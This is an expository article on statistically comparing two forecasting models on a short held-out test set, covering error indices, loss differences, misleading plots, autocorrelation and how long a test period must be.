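# Comparing two forecasting models on a short test set: what plots and error scores cannot show, and how to test the difference

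## What a comparison on held-out data is meant to establish

A forecasting model uses the information available today to predict a later value, such as tomorrow's electricity price or next quarter's inflation. To choose between two models, people usually set aside the last stretch of the record, fit both models to the rest, and check which one forecasts the held-out data more accurately on average. They then say that the winner "generalises better". That phrase can mean several different things, and a few weeks of data may be enough to support one of these claims but nearly useless for another.

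### Origins, horizons and the order of time

A time series is a list of measurements in order of date, $y_1, y_2, \dots$ The forecast origin is the last date whose data the model may use, and the horizon $h$ is the number of steps from there to the date being forecast. The forecast from origin $t$ for $h$ steps later is $\hat{y}_{t+h}$. With daily prices, a forecast for tomorrow has a horizon of 1 and a forecast for the same weekday next week has a horizon of 7. A model that forecasts well at one horizon may forecast poorly at another. Short-term dynamics may dominate one step ahead but be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where trend and season matter most (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*).

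Modellers divide the record into three parts. They use training data to fit the model's parameters, and validation data to make the choices that fitting leaves open, such as how many past days the model takes as input. They use test data only to score the finished forecasts. If a modeller looks at the test score and then changes a setting, the test set has become validation data.

Researchers commonly assign photographs or patients to training and test sets at random, but a time series should usually be split by date. A random split would put, say, a Wednesday in the test set and the Tuesday and Thursday on either side of it in the training set. The model would then be filling a gap between known neighbours, which is usually easier than forecasting. A random split could also put every Sunday in the test set, so that the model never sees a Sunday in training. However, Hewamalage and colleagues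 accept random splitting for models that take only a fixed number of past values as input, provided the series' behaviour is stable over time and the models leave no correlation in their errors.

Splitting a series by date does not prevent every leak. Smoothing or rescaling the whole series before splitting it lets information from the test period into the training data. Hewamalage and colleagues also describe a "one-day-ahead" model that takes summary statistics of the whole current day as input. Nobody can run it before midnight, so staff who work from nine to five would see each forecast only on the day it predicts.

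The test period can be used in two ways. With a fixed origin, the model forecasts the whole period from one starting date, which gives one error at each horizon. With a rolling origin, the starting date moves forward one step at a time and the model receives the new data at each step, so sixty test days give sixty one-day-ahead errors. The modeller may refit the parameters at each step or keep them unchanged.

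### From errors to a loss difference

The error of a forecast is the actual value minus the forecast, $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$. A loss turns that error into a penalty, most often its absolute value or its square. An error index summarises the losses over all $n$ forecasts in the test set, and four indices are common:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |e_t| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2}$$

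$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left|\frac{e_t}{y_t}\right| \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are in the units of the data. The mean squared error (MSE) is the square of the RMSE. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value, so it becomes very large when that value is close to zero. R-squared compares the model with a constant forecast equal to $\bar{y}$, the mean of the test period. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts with the same MSE as the constant, and negative for forecasts with a higher MSE. Nobody could have issued the constant forecast, since $\bar{y}$ is unknown until the test period is over.

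Here are four days of invented prices with forecasts from two models.

| Day | Actual price | Forecast A | Forecast B | Absolute error, A | Absolute error, B | Absolute loss, A minus B | Squared loss, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 54 | 47 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 60 | 58 | 65 | 2 | 5 | −3 | −21 |
| 3 | 40 | 43 | 46 | 3 | 6 | −3 | −27 |
| 4 | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 125 |

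Both models have an MAE of 6, but model B has the better RMSE (6.5 against 8.0) and R-squared (0.88 against 0.82), while model A has the better MAPE (8.9% against 10.1%). RMSE and R-squared use squared errors, which give most of the weight to the price spike on day 4, where A missed badly. MAPE divides each error by the price, which gives extra weight to day 3, when the price was low and B missed badly. Which model is better therefore depends on the loss, which should be chosen according to how errors affect the user.

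The last two columns hold the loss difference, the quantity on which nearly all formal comparisons rest:

$$d_t = L(e_{A,t}) - L(e_{B,t})$$

Here $L$ is the chosen loss, and a negative $d_t$ means that A did better on that occasion. The mean of the $d_t$ is the difference between the two average losses. For squared loss it is 21 in the table, which is A's MSE of 63.5 minus B's 42.5. Working with differences helps because both models forecast the same days, so a chaotic week that raises both losses by a similar amount largely cancels out in $d_t$.

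A model's expected loss is its average loss over all the occasions that the process could produce. The test set is one sample of those occasions, so its mean loss difference, $\bar{d}$, estimates the expected loss difference, $E(d_t)$, as a poll of a thousand voters estimates the opinion of the whole electorate.

### One forecast always has the lower score

Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, illustrates the difference between sample error and expected error with two forecasts of US inflation, one from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the other from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. In his hypothetical sample, the survey has an MSE of 1.80 and the bond market 1.92. The survey's MSE is about 6% lower, but this alone doesn't show that surveys generally forecast inflation better than bonds do.

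Even if two models have exactly the same expected loss, one will have a lower average loss on any given sample, barring an exact tie, because their errors vary from sample to sample. The ranking alone therefore cannot show whether the better-scoring forecast is, in Diebold's words, "truly superior or merely lucky".

In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random shock with a mean of zero, so no method can do better in expectation than the naive forecast, which repeats the last value. If enough complex models are trained on such a series, some will still beat the naive forecast on a short test set. Hewamalage and colleagues attribute any such win to pure chance and expect a large enough data set to reveal this. They also count wind speeds and stock prices among the series that are close to random walks, so the problem can arise with real data.

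### Four claims behind "generalises better"

The claim that one model's forecasts were better in this period is about the past, and the test set settles it by arithmetic. It involves no inference about a wider population, so it needs no significance test. The comparison still has to be fair. The loss should be fixed in advance, which is one of the principles listed in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001), and the inputs should be those available when each forecast would have been made. Statistical agencies revise most macroeconomic series, and Diebold complains that researchers rarely go back to the figures as first published. He still finds such claims useful because they help to show when and why a model did well, and he gives the example of research which concluded that stock returns were forecastable in recessions but not in expansions.

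*They will be better in future periods like this one.* For this claim, the test set is a sample, and its size matters. It needs to contain many forecast occasions and cover the conditions in which people will use the forecasts. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, describes the simplest version of the problem. A company wants an instrument with a built-in program that classifies blood cells. It will ship one fixed program, so only that program's accuracy on future cells matters, and a large separate test set is enough to choose between two candidates. This is easy because the cells are drawn independently. Successive days are not independent, so sixty of them usually carry less information than sixty independent draws. They may also all come from one season, and errors from a quiet stretch of shop sales are a poor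 guide to errors at Christmas. The claim also covers only periods like the test period. If the process changes afterwards, no way of dividing up the old data would have revealed it.

A comparison may be meant to show that one model and its training procedure will generally do better than another when they are refitted. Dietterich's example is a junk-mail filter that learns from the messages each user flags, so the training data vary as well as the test data, and each user ends up with a different fitted filter. A procedure that is no better on average can score better on one training set, and a neural network can come out differently from the same data if its random starting weights change. Testing this claim therefore requires training both procedures on each of several training sets, and repeating the runs wherever training involves chance, however long the test set is. For a time series,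 that means refitting at many forecast origins.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the expected loss of the model fitted to the training data at hand, which matters to somebody about to deploy it, from the average expected loss of the fitting procedure over many training sets of the same size, which matters to somebody comparing procedures. They proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the held-out part, comes closer to estimating the second quantity than the first. They also found that the usual error bars can be much too narrow, because the same observations serve for both training and testing. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 input variables, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

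Forecasters disagree about how to test claims about models. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, designed tests that include the effects of estimating parameters from limited data in the comparison. Diebold insists that the test named after him was meant to compare forecasts, not models.

The claim that a method is better on other series needs evidence from many series, chosen to resemble the ones the claim covers. Dietterich calls the corresponding question for classifiers perhaps the most fundamental and difficult in machine learning. Ten years of test data on German electricity prices are only one series. The analysis also has to account for the uncertainty in each comparison. Dietterich criticizes counting wins across data sets because it ignores that uncertainty. Series that respond to the same shocks, as many did to Covid-19, provide less evidence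 than the same number of independent series.

Training two networks once and scoring them on two months of one market shows only which set of forecasts was closer to the actual values during those two months. Any broader claim, such as that one architecture is superior, is extrapolation. It may be correct, but the data provide no evidence about most of it.

### Null hypothesis, p-value, confidence interval, power

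People often misread the statistical terms used for these inferences. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread errors in every group, including statisticians.

In Diebold's inflation example, the mean squared loss is 1.80 for the survey forecasts and 1.92 for the bond forecasts, so the difference, survey minus bonds, is −0.12. He gives no sample size, so suppose there are 100 independent quarterly forecasts and their squared-loss differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the mean difference, the typical distance between such a mean and the true value, is then 1.5/√100 = 0.15.

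The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, here that the expected loss difference is zero. Testing it does not imply that anyone believes the two forecasts are equally good.

The p-value is the probability of a mean loss difference at least as far from zero as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the test were true. In the example it is about 0.42, so a gap this large would be common between equally good forecasts. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is 0.05 or less. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so the p-value cannot be the probability of that hypothesis. A p-value of 0.42 therefore does not mean there is a 42% chance that the forecasts are equally good.

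A 95% confidence interval is the range of true differences that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. Here it runs from −0.41 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with a survey that is much better than the bond market and with one that is somewhat worse. Over many valid uses, 95% of the intervals this method produces contain the true value, but that does not give this particular interval a 95% chance of containing it. Intervals are still harder to misread than p-values alone. In one set of studies in the review by Lytsy and colleagues, 39% of Australian students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect", against 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

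Power is the probability, calculated before the data come in, that a test will detect a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. If the survey's true advantage were exactly 0.12, a test on these 100 quarters would detect it only about 13% of the time. High power does not turn a non-significant result into proof of equality. A test with 90% power would miss a difference of the stated size in 10% of repeated uses, but Greenland and colleagues warn against reading that 10% as the chance that a particular "no difference" verdict is wrong. They also calculate that when two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, a common target, one is significant and the other is not about a third of the time. Likewise, tests on two periods can give different results for the same pair of models even when nothing has changed between the periods.

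## Looking at plots and error scores: what they show and what they hide

Most people comparing two forecasts look first at a chart of the forecasts against the actual values, then at a table of error scores. The chart is good for catching obvious mistakes, such as a forecast that drops to zero every Sunday or runs at ten times the right level, but it is a poor way to choose between two reasonable models, however long the test period is. The scores are better for that, but on a short test set they can depend mostly on a few days.

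### A forecast that copies yesterday

If a price rises or falls by one euro each day on the toss of a fair coin, it is a random walk, and the naive forecast is the best one available. On a chart, the forecast line is the price line moved one day to the right. If the chart covers several months, a day is about a millimetre wide and the two lines look like one. But the forecast contains no information about whether the price will go up or down.

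Its R-squared is also high. The naive forecast misses by exactly one euro every day, so its MSE is exactly 1, and

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{s^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the prices in the test period. For this walk, the variance over $n$ days averages $(n^2-1)/(6n)$, or roughly $n/6$, because a random walk strays further the longer it runs.

| Test days | Average variance of the price | MSE of the naive forecast | R-squared at that variance |
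|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 60 | 10.0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 250 | 41.7 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 166.7 | 1 | 0.994 |

The forecast is equally uninformative in every row. A simple check is to score the daily changes instead of the levels. The naive forecast predicts a change of zero every day, so its R-squared for changes is zero or slightly negative.

Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, found the same pattern in the S&P 500. They forecast the index's closing level one day ahead over 966 trading days, from September 2021 to July 2025, using linear regressions and recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. In the charts, the best models' forecasts follow the index closely. Every model had a correlation of about 0.997 with the actual closes, but so did the naive forecast, at 0.9973. No model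 had a lower average RMSE than the naive forecast's 53.16 index points, and the best network averaged 53.97 over thirty training runs. Correlation is an even weaker measure than R-squared here, because adding 500 points to every forecast would not change it.

Hewamalage and colleagues explain that such charts mislead because the eye judges the horizontal distance between two lines, while the error is the vertical distance. If a price jumps from 50 to 80, the naive forecast makes the same jump a day later. The lines look close together, but the forecast for the day of the jump was wrong by 30. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest a scatter plot of actual values against forecasts, which removes the time axis. For a slow series, even those points lie close to the diagonal, because the level varies much more than the daily change. A stricter version plots the actual change against the forecast change.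 On this plot, the naive forecast gives a vertical line at zero, and a model that has learned little more than to copy yesterday's value gives a shapeless cloud.

A plot can also make a good forecast look bad. If the forecast origin is fixed, the naive forecast of a random walk is a flat line across the whole test period. This looks wrong because the series will clearly not stay constant, yet no other forecast has a lower expected squared error. Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that plots are mostly for sanity checks and that decisions should rest mainly on error measures.

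It is hard to rank two models from a chart when both follow the series. Suppose a chart of the S&P 500 is 10 centimetres tall and covers 2,500 index points. An error of 53 points is then about 2 millimetres. The difference in RMSE between the naive forecast and the best network is 0.03 millimetres on this chart, much less than the thickness of the lines.

Specialists disagree when they judge such charts. For *In Defense of Metrics* (2023), Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues asked 622 experts to compare more than 14,000 pairs of hydrographs (charts of a river's flow over time) from 13 models. Their conference summary, *Peeking Inside Hydrologists' Minds* (2023), reports that ratings were highly inconsistent between people. Where the experts did agree, a small set of numerical scores was enough to predict their most likely verdict. This is a good argument for using scores, because visual judgement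 added little to them in the cases where it was reliable.

### The same scores on two scales

Charts of error scores can also mislead. A radar plot has one spoke for each data set, and each model's scores form a ring around the centre. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, drew radar plots of the same MSEs on an absolute scale and on a relative scale with uniform axes. The absolute scale exaggerated differences that were imperceptible on the relative one and hid large differences on two of the data sets.

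In Brigato and colleagues' results on Australian rainfall data, the best of five models had an MSE of 0.838 and the worst 0.855, a difference of 2%. These two models sit at opposite ends of an axis running from 0.838 to 0.855, but almost on the same spot if the axis starts at zero. On benzene measurements, the MSEs ranged from 0.008 to 0.092, a factor of eleven. That gap takes up less than 2% of an axis that also includes the largest MSE on their brain-signal data, 4.59. They point to two published comparisons that used radar plots with absolute scales. A bar chart whose axis begins just below the shortest bar also distorts the gaps. Dividing each score by the naive forecast's score and starting the axis at zero makes the sizes of the gaps comparable across datasets.

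### What each index does on a short sample

Hydrologists use the R-squared formula under the name Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) to score models of river flow. Its denominator is the variance of the test period, which is the same for two models scored on the same days, so R-squared always ranks them as RMSE does. But the gap between their R-squared values depends on the period. In the earlier example of four daily prices, the MSEs were 63.5 and 42.5 and the variance of the prices was 350, so the R-squared values were 0.82 and 0.88. With the same errors in a calm period with a variance of 70, they would be 0.09 and 0.39. In a turbulent period with a variance of 3,500, they would be 0.982 and 0.988, and the models would look almost equally good.

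The dependence on variance also makes scores from different periods hard to combine. *Technical Note* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model has an NSE of 0.77 on one stretch of a river's record and 0.75 on a stretch with a large peak in flow, but 0.80 on the two together. The peak raises the variance of the combined record, so the constant forecast used as the baseline does worse there than on the first stretch alone. Klotz, Gauch and colleagues proved that the overall NSE can't be lower than the worst NSE among the parts, but it can be higher than the best.

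They also show that a short test period can make a sound model look bad. For one river in a dry region, the NSE was above 0.7 over the whole validation period but below zero in four single years, and below −0.5 in two of those. Anyone who had tested the model on just one of those years might have rejected it. Klotz and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the NSE itself, because in some years the average flow was an extremely good estimate of the flow on any given day. To check this, they suggest a variant of the NSE whose denominator stays fixed at the variance of the training period. MSE does not have this problem, because its value for the whole period always lies between the lowest and highest values for the parts.

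RMSE and MAE are not comparable from one period to another. Williams argued in 2025 that hydrologists should use them instead of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) and the related Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), because both of those mix a model's accuracy with the variability of the flow. Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Williams (2025)*, replied that RMSE and MAE have the same fault when used to compare one place with another. Variable rivers tend to produce large errors. By the same reasoning, a model with a low RMSE in a quiet fortnight is not necessarily better than one with a higher RMSE in a stormy fortnight.

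A few large squared errors can also distort a comparison, even when both models forecast the same days. In *The Abuse of Popular Performance Metrics in Hydrologic Modeling*, Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021) found substantial sampling uncertainty in NSE and KGE across a large sample of river catchments. They traced it to the heavy tails of the squared errors, in which very large values occur often enough for a few data points to strongly influence the score. They consider it essential to quantify this uncertainty when comparing competing models.

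Suppose two models forecast a price for 60 days. On 58 ordinary days, model A misses by 4 euros and model B by 5. On two days with price spikes, A misses by 40 and B by 30.

| Days scored | MAE, A | MAE, B | RMSE, A | RMSE, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| The 58 ordinary days | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

B has the lower RMSE over the whole period, although A's forecast was closer on 58 of the 60 days. The two spikes account for 78% of A's total squared error. If the test period had not included them, A would have scored better on both indices.

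*Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues, 2020) recommends measures based on absolute errors because in most electricity trading, costs and profits depend linearly on the forecast error. A buyer whom one extreme price could bankrupt would reasonably disagree, but only two of the sixty observations in this test set are relevant to that buyer.

**MAPE** fails when the actual values are small. If a forecast is 5.50 euros and the price turns out to be 0.50, the percentage error is 1,000%. If 59 other days each had an error of 10%, the MAPE would be 26.5%, and that one day would account for nearly two thirds of it. Electricity prices can also be negative or zero, and at zero the percentage error is undefined. Lago and colleagues find MAPE uninformative for electricity prices because periods of low prices usually dominate it. Hewamalage and colleagues found papers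 that use it on series with values between −1 and 1, apparently because the researchers thought it was a general-purpose measure.

The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides the error by the average size of the forecast and the actual value:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{2\,|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{|y_t| + |\hat{y}_t|}$$

The problem with the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) is that a term reaches 200% whenever the forecast and the actual value have opposite signs, even if they are 0.10 and −0.10. Lago and colleagues object instead that its distribution, like that of any percentage error, has no defined mean. This can't be right for the version they print, because no term in it can exceed 200%.

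Lago and colleagues recommend the relative MAE, which is the model's MAE divided by the MAE of a naive forecast on the same test days. For electricity, their naive forecast is the price at the same hour a week earlier. A value above 1 means that the model did worse than the naive forecast. The best network in the S&P 500 study has a relative RMSE of 1.015, so it did slightly worse than the naive forecast, which a correlation of 0.997 does not show. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides by the naive forecast's errors from the training period instead. Lago and colleagues point out that this makes a model look better if the training period had spikes and the test period had none. The relative MAE ranks models on one test set exactly as MAE does, so it is just as sensitive to the choice of days.

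Every error score also depends on what the modeller uses as the actual value. According to Sitaula and Opitz, some studies of share prices smooth the test set as well as the training set, then score the forecasts against the smoothed prices. They estimate that this can lower the RMSE by 10 to 20 index points without bringing the forecasts any closer to the real prices.

### Plots of the loss difference

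Some stretches of a series are harder to forecast than others, which *Beyond Model Ranking* (2025) calls "predictability drift". In that paper's comparison, both models' errors rose sharply when the predictable share of a series fell. An average over the test set combines the easy and hard stretches into one number. Taking the loss difference, $d_t$, removes much of the difficulty the models share, and plotting it shows when one model did better than the other.

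The simplest plot shows $d_t$ as one bar per day. In the 60-day example with squared loss, $d_t$ is −9 on every ordinary day, in A's favour, and +700 on each of the two spike days, in B's. The mean is +14.6, which is unlike the value on any of the sixty days. The bars show this at a glance, and the reader can then check the data to see what happened on the spike days.

A running sum of the differences, $S_t = d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_t$, makes small but persistent advantages easier to see. A steady slope means that one model keeps gaining, a jump means that one day had a large effect, and a reversal of slope means that the other model has started to gain. If the spikes are on days 20 and 41, the sum falls to −171, jumps to 529, falls to 349, jumps to 1,049 and ends at 878. Dividing the last value by 60 gives the mean difference.

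Running sums can also mislead. If two forecasts are equally good and their loss differences are independent from day to day, the sum is a random walk, which can by chance produce long slopes that look like real trends. The typical distance of the endpoint from zero is then the standard deviation of $d_t$ times $\sqrt{n}$. In the example this is about 127 × √60, or 990, so an endpoint of 878 is not unusual for equally good forecasts.

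The next plot shows the autocorrelations of the loss difference, which measure how closely its values $k$ days apart resemble each other:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{n} (d_t - \bar{d})(d_{t-k} - \bar{d})}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} (d_t - \bar{d})^2}$$

For 60 independent values, about 95% of the $r_k$ should lie between −0.25 and 0.25. Tall positive bars at the first few lags mean that the 60 days carry less information than 60 independent days would. A tall bar at lag 7 suggests that one model is better on certain weekdays. Short bars don't rule out autocorrelation, because 60 days are too few to reveal a modest one reliably and outliers can mask it. In the example, $r_1$ is about −0.04, although A won by the same margin on every day but two.

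For models that forecast many steps at once, Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, recommend examining the error of each forecast window separately. They use a Q-Q plot, which plots the sorted errors against the values expected from a reference distribution. Windows with abrupt shifts or extreme outliers stand apart from the rest. A large error in such a window may reflect irregular data rather than a bad model. The same plot works for loss differences.

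Finally, the modeller should recompute the mean loss difference without its few largest values. These should be chosen by absolute size, whichever model they favour, and the number to drop should be decided in advance. In the example, dropping two values changes the mean from +14.6 to −9, which reverses the ranking. The modeller should report both means so that readers can see how much of the result depends on those two days. The trimmed mean is not a better estimate, because spikes will happen again and cost money.

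## Working out how long the test period must be

Two models forecast an electricity price once a day for 90 days. Model A has an MAE of 10.0 euros and model B has 9.5, so the mean loss difference, $\bar{d}$, is 0.5 euros in B's favour. The daily loss difference has a standard deviation of 3 euros. The required length of the test period depends on the standard error of $\bar{d}$.

### Independent days

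If the loss differences on different days are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the variances add up, so the sum over $n$ days has variance $n\sigma^2$. The mean is that sum divided by $n$, and dividing a quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \qquad \text{SE}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In the example, the standard error is 3/√90, or 0.32 euros. Dividing the mean by its standard error gives a t statistic of 1.58. The difference is not significant at the 0.05 level, because t would have to be beyond about ±1.96. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so halving it takes four times as many days.

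### Why it helps when both models make the same mistakes

The standard deviation of 3 euros belongs to the difference between the two losses. If the losses themselves have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $r$, then

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Each model's absolute error might vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 7.5 euros, which is typical of normally distributed errors with an MAE of 10 euros. If the two models' absolute errors were uncorrelated, their difference would have a standard deviation of 10.6 euros. A correlation of 0.92 reduces it to 3 euros. Without that correlation, the modeller would need 12.5 times as many days to estimate the mean difference with the same precision.

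This is why error bars on the two separate scores are a poor guide to which model is better. In the example, each MAE has a standard error of 0.79, so the 95% intervals run from about 8.5 to 11.5 for A and from 8.0 to 11.0 for B. They overlap almost completely, although the standard error of the difference is only 0.32. *Observation-guided Interpolation Using Graph Neural Networks for High-Resolution Nowcasting in Switzerland* (2025), a study of very short-range weather forecasts, reports uncertainty only for differences between models, because each model's own score varies so much with the weather.

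Pairing two models' scores can settle which model is better even when the sample is quite small. *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* (2023) compares methods of adding fine detail to coarse weather data. The variance of the difference between two models' scores was much smaller than the variance of either score, and the new model beat the baseline on all 205 test occasions.

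### Correlated days

Successive loss differences are often correlated, because one model may forecast better throughout a week-long cold spell and because forecasts made several steps ahead overlap. For example, two seven-day-ahead forecasts made on successive days have six days of unforeseen events in common.

Let $\gamma_k$ be the autocovariance at lag $k$, meaning the covariance between loss differences $k$ days apart, so that $\gamma_0 = \sigma^2$. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances between every day and every other day, plus each day's own variance. For three days this gives $3\gamma_0 + 4\gamma_1 + 2\gamma_2$, because there are two neighbouring pairs and one pair two days apart, and each pair counts twice. For $n$ days there are $n-k$ pairs at lag $k$, so

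$$\text{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\gamma_k\right]$$

If the correlation dies out within a few days and the test period is much longer than that, the factor $1-k/n$ is close to 1 for every lag that matters. The bracket is then approximately the long-run variance, $\omega^2$:

$$\omega^2 = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma_k \qquad \text{SE}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\omega}{\sqrt{n}}$$

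The effective sample size is the number of independent days that would give the same standard error:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\omega^2}$$

The simplest model of autocorrelation is the first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1). Each day's deviation from the mean is a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the previous day's deviation plus fresh noise. The correlation between days $k$ apart is then $\rho^k$, and these correlations add up to $\rho/(1-\rho)$, so

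$$\omega^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho} \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

In the running example, the loss differences have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.4, so their long-run variance is 9 × 1.4/0.6 = 21, compared with an ordinary variance of 9. The 90 days therefore carry as much information as about 39 independent days. The standard error rises from 0.32 to 0.48, t falls from 1.58 to 1.035, and the p-value is about 0.30. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from −0.45 to 1.45 euros, so A could be somewhat better than B, or B could be much better than A.

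The effective sample size is uncertain. An autocorrelation of 0.4 estimated from 90 days has a standard error of about 0.1, so the true value could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6. The effective sample would be 60 days at 0.2 and 22 days at 0.6. Methods that estimate the long-run variance without assuming an AR(1) also rely on autocovariances from the same 90 days.

### From the standard error to a number of days

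A test at the 0.05 level is significant when $\bar{d}$ is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is $\delta$, then $\bar{d}$ varies around $\delta$ from one test period to the next. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. For 80% power, $\delta$ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Replacing the standard error by $\omega/\sqrt{n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

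$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\omega^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,\omega^2}{\delta^2}$$

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the multiplier becomes 10.5. In the example, detecting a true gap of 0.5 euros with 80% power takes $n$ = 7.85 × 21/0.25, or about 660 days. If the days were independent, about 283 would be enough.

| Test days | Smallest significant gap (euros) | Power if the true gap is 0.5 | Average size of the significant gaps (euros) |
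|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.64 | 9% | 2.0 |
| 90 | 0.95 | 18% | 1.2 |
| 180 | 0.67 | 31% | 0.89 |
| 365 | 0.47 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 660 | 0.35 | 80% | 0.56 |

The table uses the normal distribution. Student's t distribution, which accounts for the standard deviation being estimated, raises the smallest significant gap at 90 days from 0.95 to about 0.96.

The last column shows a less obvious problem with short test periods. At 90 days, the observed gap must be nearly twice the true gap of 0.5 euros to be significant. The significant gaps average 1.2 euros, so reporting only significant results from such tests overstates the advantage by a factor of about 2.4. A longer test period makes a significant result more likely and the reported gap more accurate.

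The value of $\delta$ should be the smallest gap that would matter to the user, such as one large enough to cover the cost of switching models. The gap observed in a short test is too uncertain to use instead. The required length is inversely proportional to the square of $\delta$, so a gap of 1 euro needs about 165 days, while a gap of 0.25 euros needs more than seven years. The variance and autocorrelation have to come from other data, such as the validation period, and the calculation is reliable only if the test period resembles those data. If the autocorrelation in the example were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the test would need about 420 days, and if it were 0.6, about 1,130.

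### Ashley's critical ratios for economic forecasts

Economists usually compare MSEs. Their series are often quarterly, so 80 observations take twenty years to collect. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, used simulation to find how large an improvement must be to reach significance at the 5% level.

Ashley generated pairs of error series with a mean of zero and equal true variance, so that neither model was better. Each pair had a chosen correlation between the two series and a chosen autocorrelation within each. For each of a million pairs, Ashley divided the sample variance of one series by that of the other. The critical ratio is the value that only 5% of these ratios exceeded, and a real comparison needs a ratio at least that high to count as significant. The table gives some of the results for normally distributed errors that follow an AR(1) process.

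| Autocorrelation of each model's errors | Correlation between the models' errors | 10 forecasts | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.18 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.77 | 1.96 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.22 | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.84 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.31 | 2.04 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.40 |

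With ten forecasts and uncorrelated errors, one model's MSE must be more than three times the other's for the difference to be statistically significant. Correlation between the two models' errors greatly lowers this critical ratio, and autocorrelation within each model's errors raises it. Heavier tails matter mainly when the models' errors are uncorrelated. With 80 forecasts, replacing normal errors with Student's t errors (five degrees of freedom) raises the critical ratio from 1.45 to 1.81 if the models' errors are uncorrelated, but only from 1.18 to 1.19 if their correlation is 0.9.

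Ashley concludes that a 20% reduction in MSE typically needs more than 100 observations to be significant, and that test periods much shorter than 40 observations are unlikely to be adequate. The first figure is somewhat too strict because Ashley treats an MSE ratio of 1.20 as a 20% reduction, when a 20% reduction, such as from 1.25 to 1.00, gives a ratio of 1.25. At that ratio, 80 forecasts are enough if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9 and an autocorrelation of no more than 0.5. If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.5, about 160 forecasts are needed even without autocorrelation. These lengths are enough for an observed reduction of 20% to be significant. If the true reduction is 20%, the observed one will be smaller about half the time, so good power requires longer test periods.

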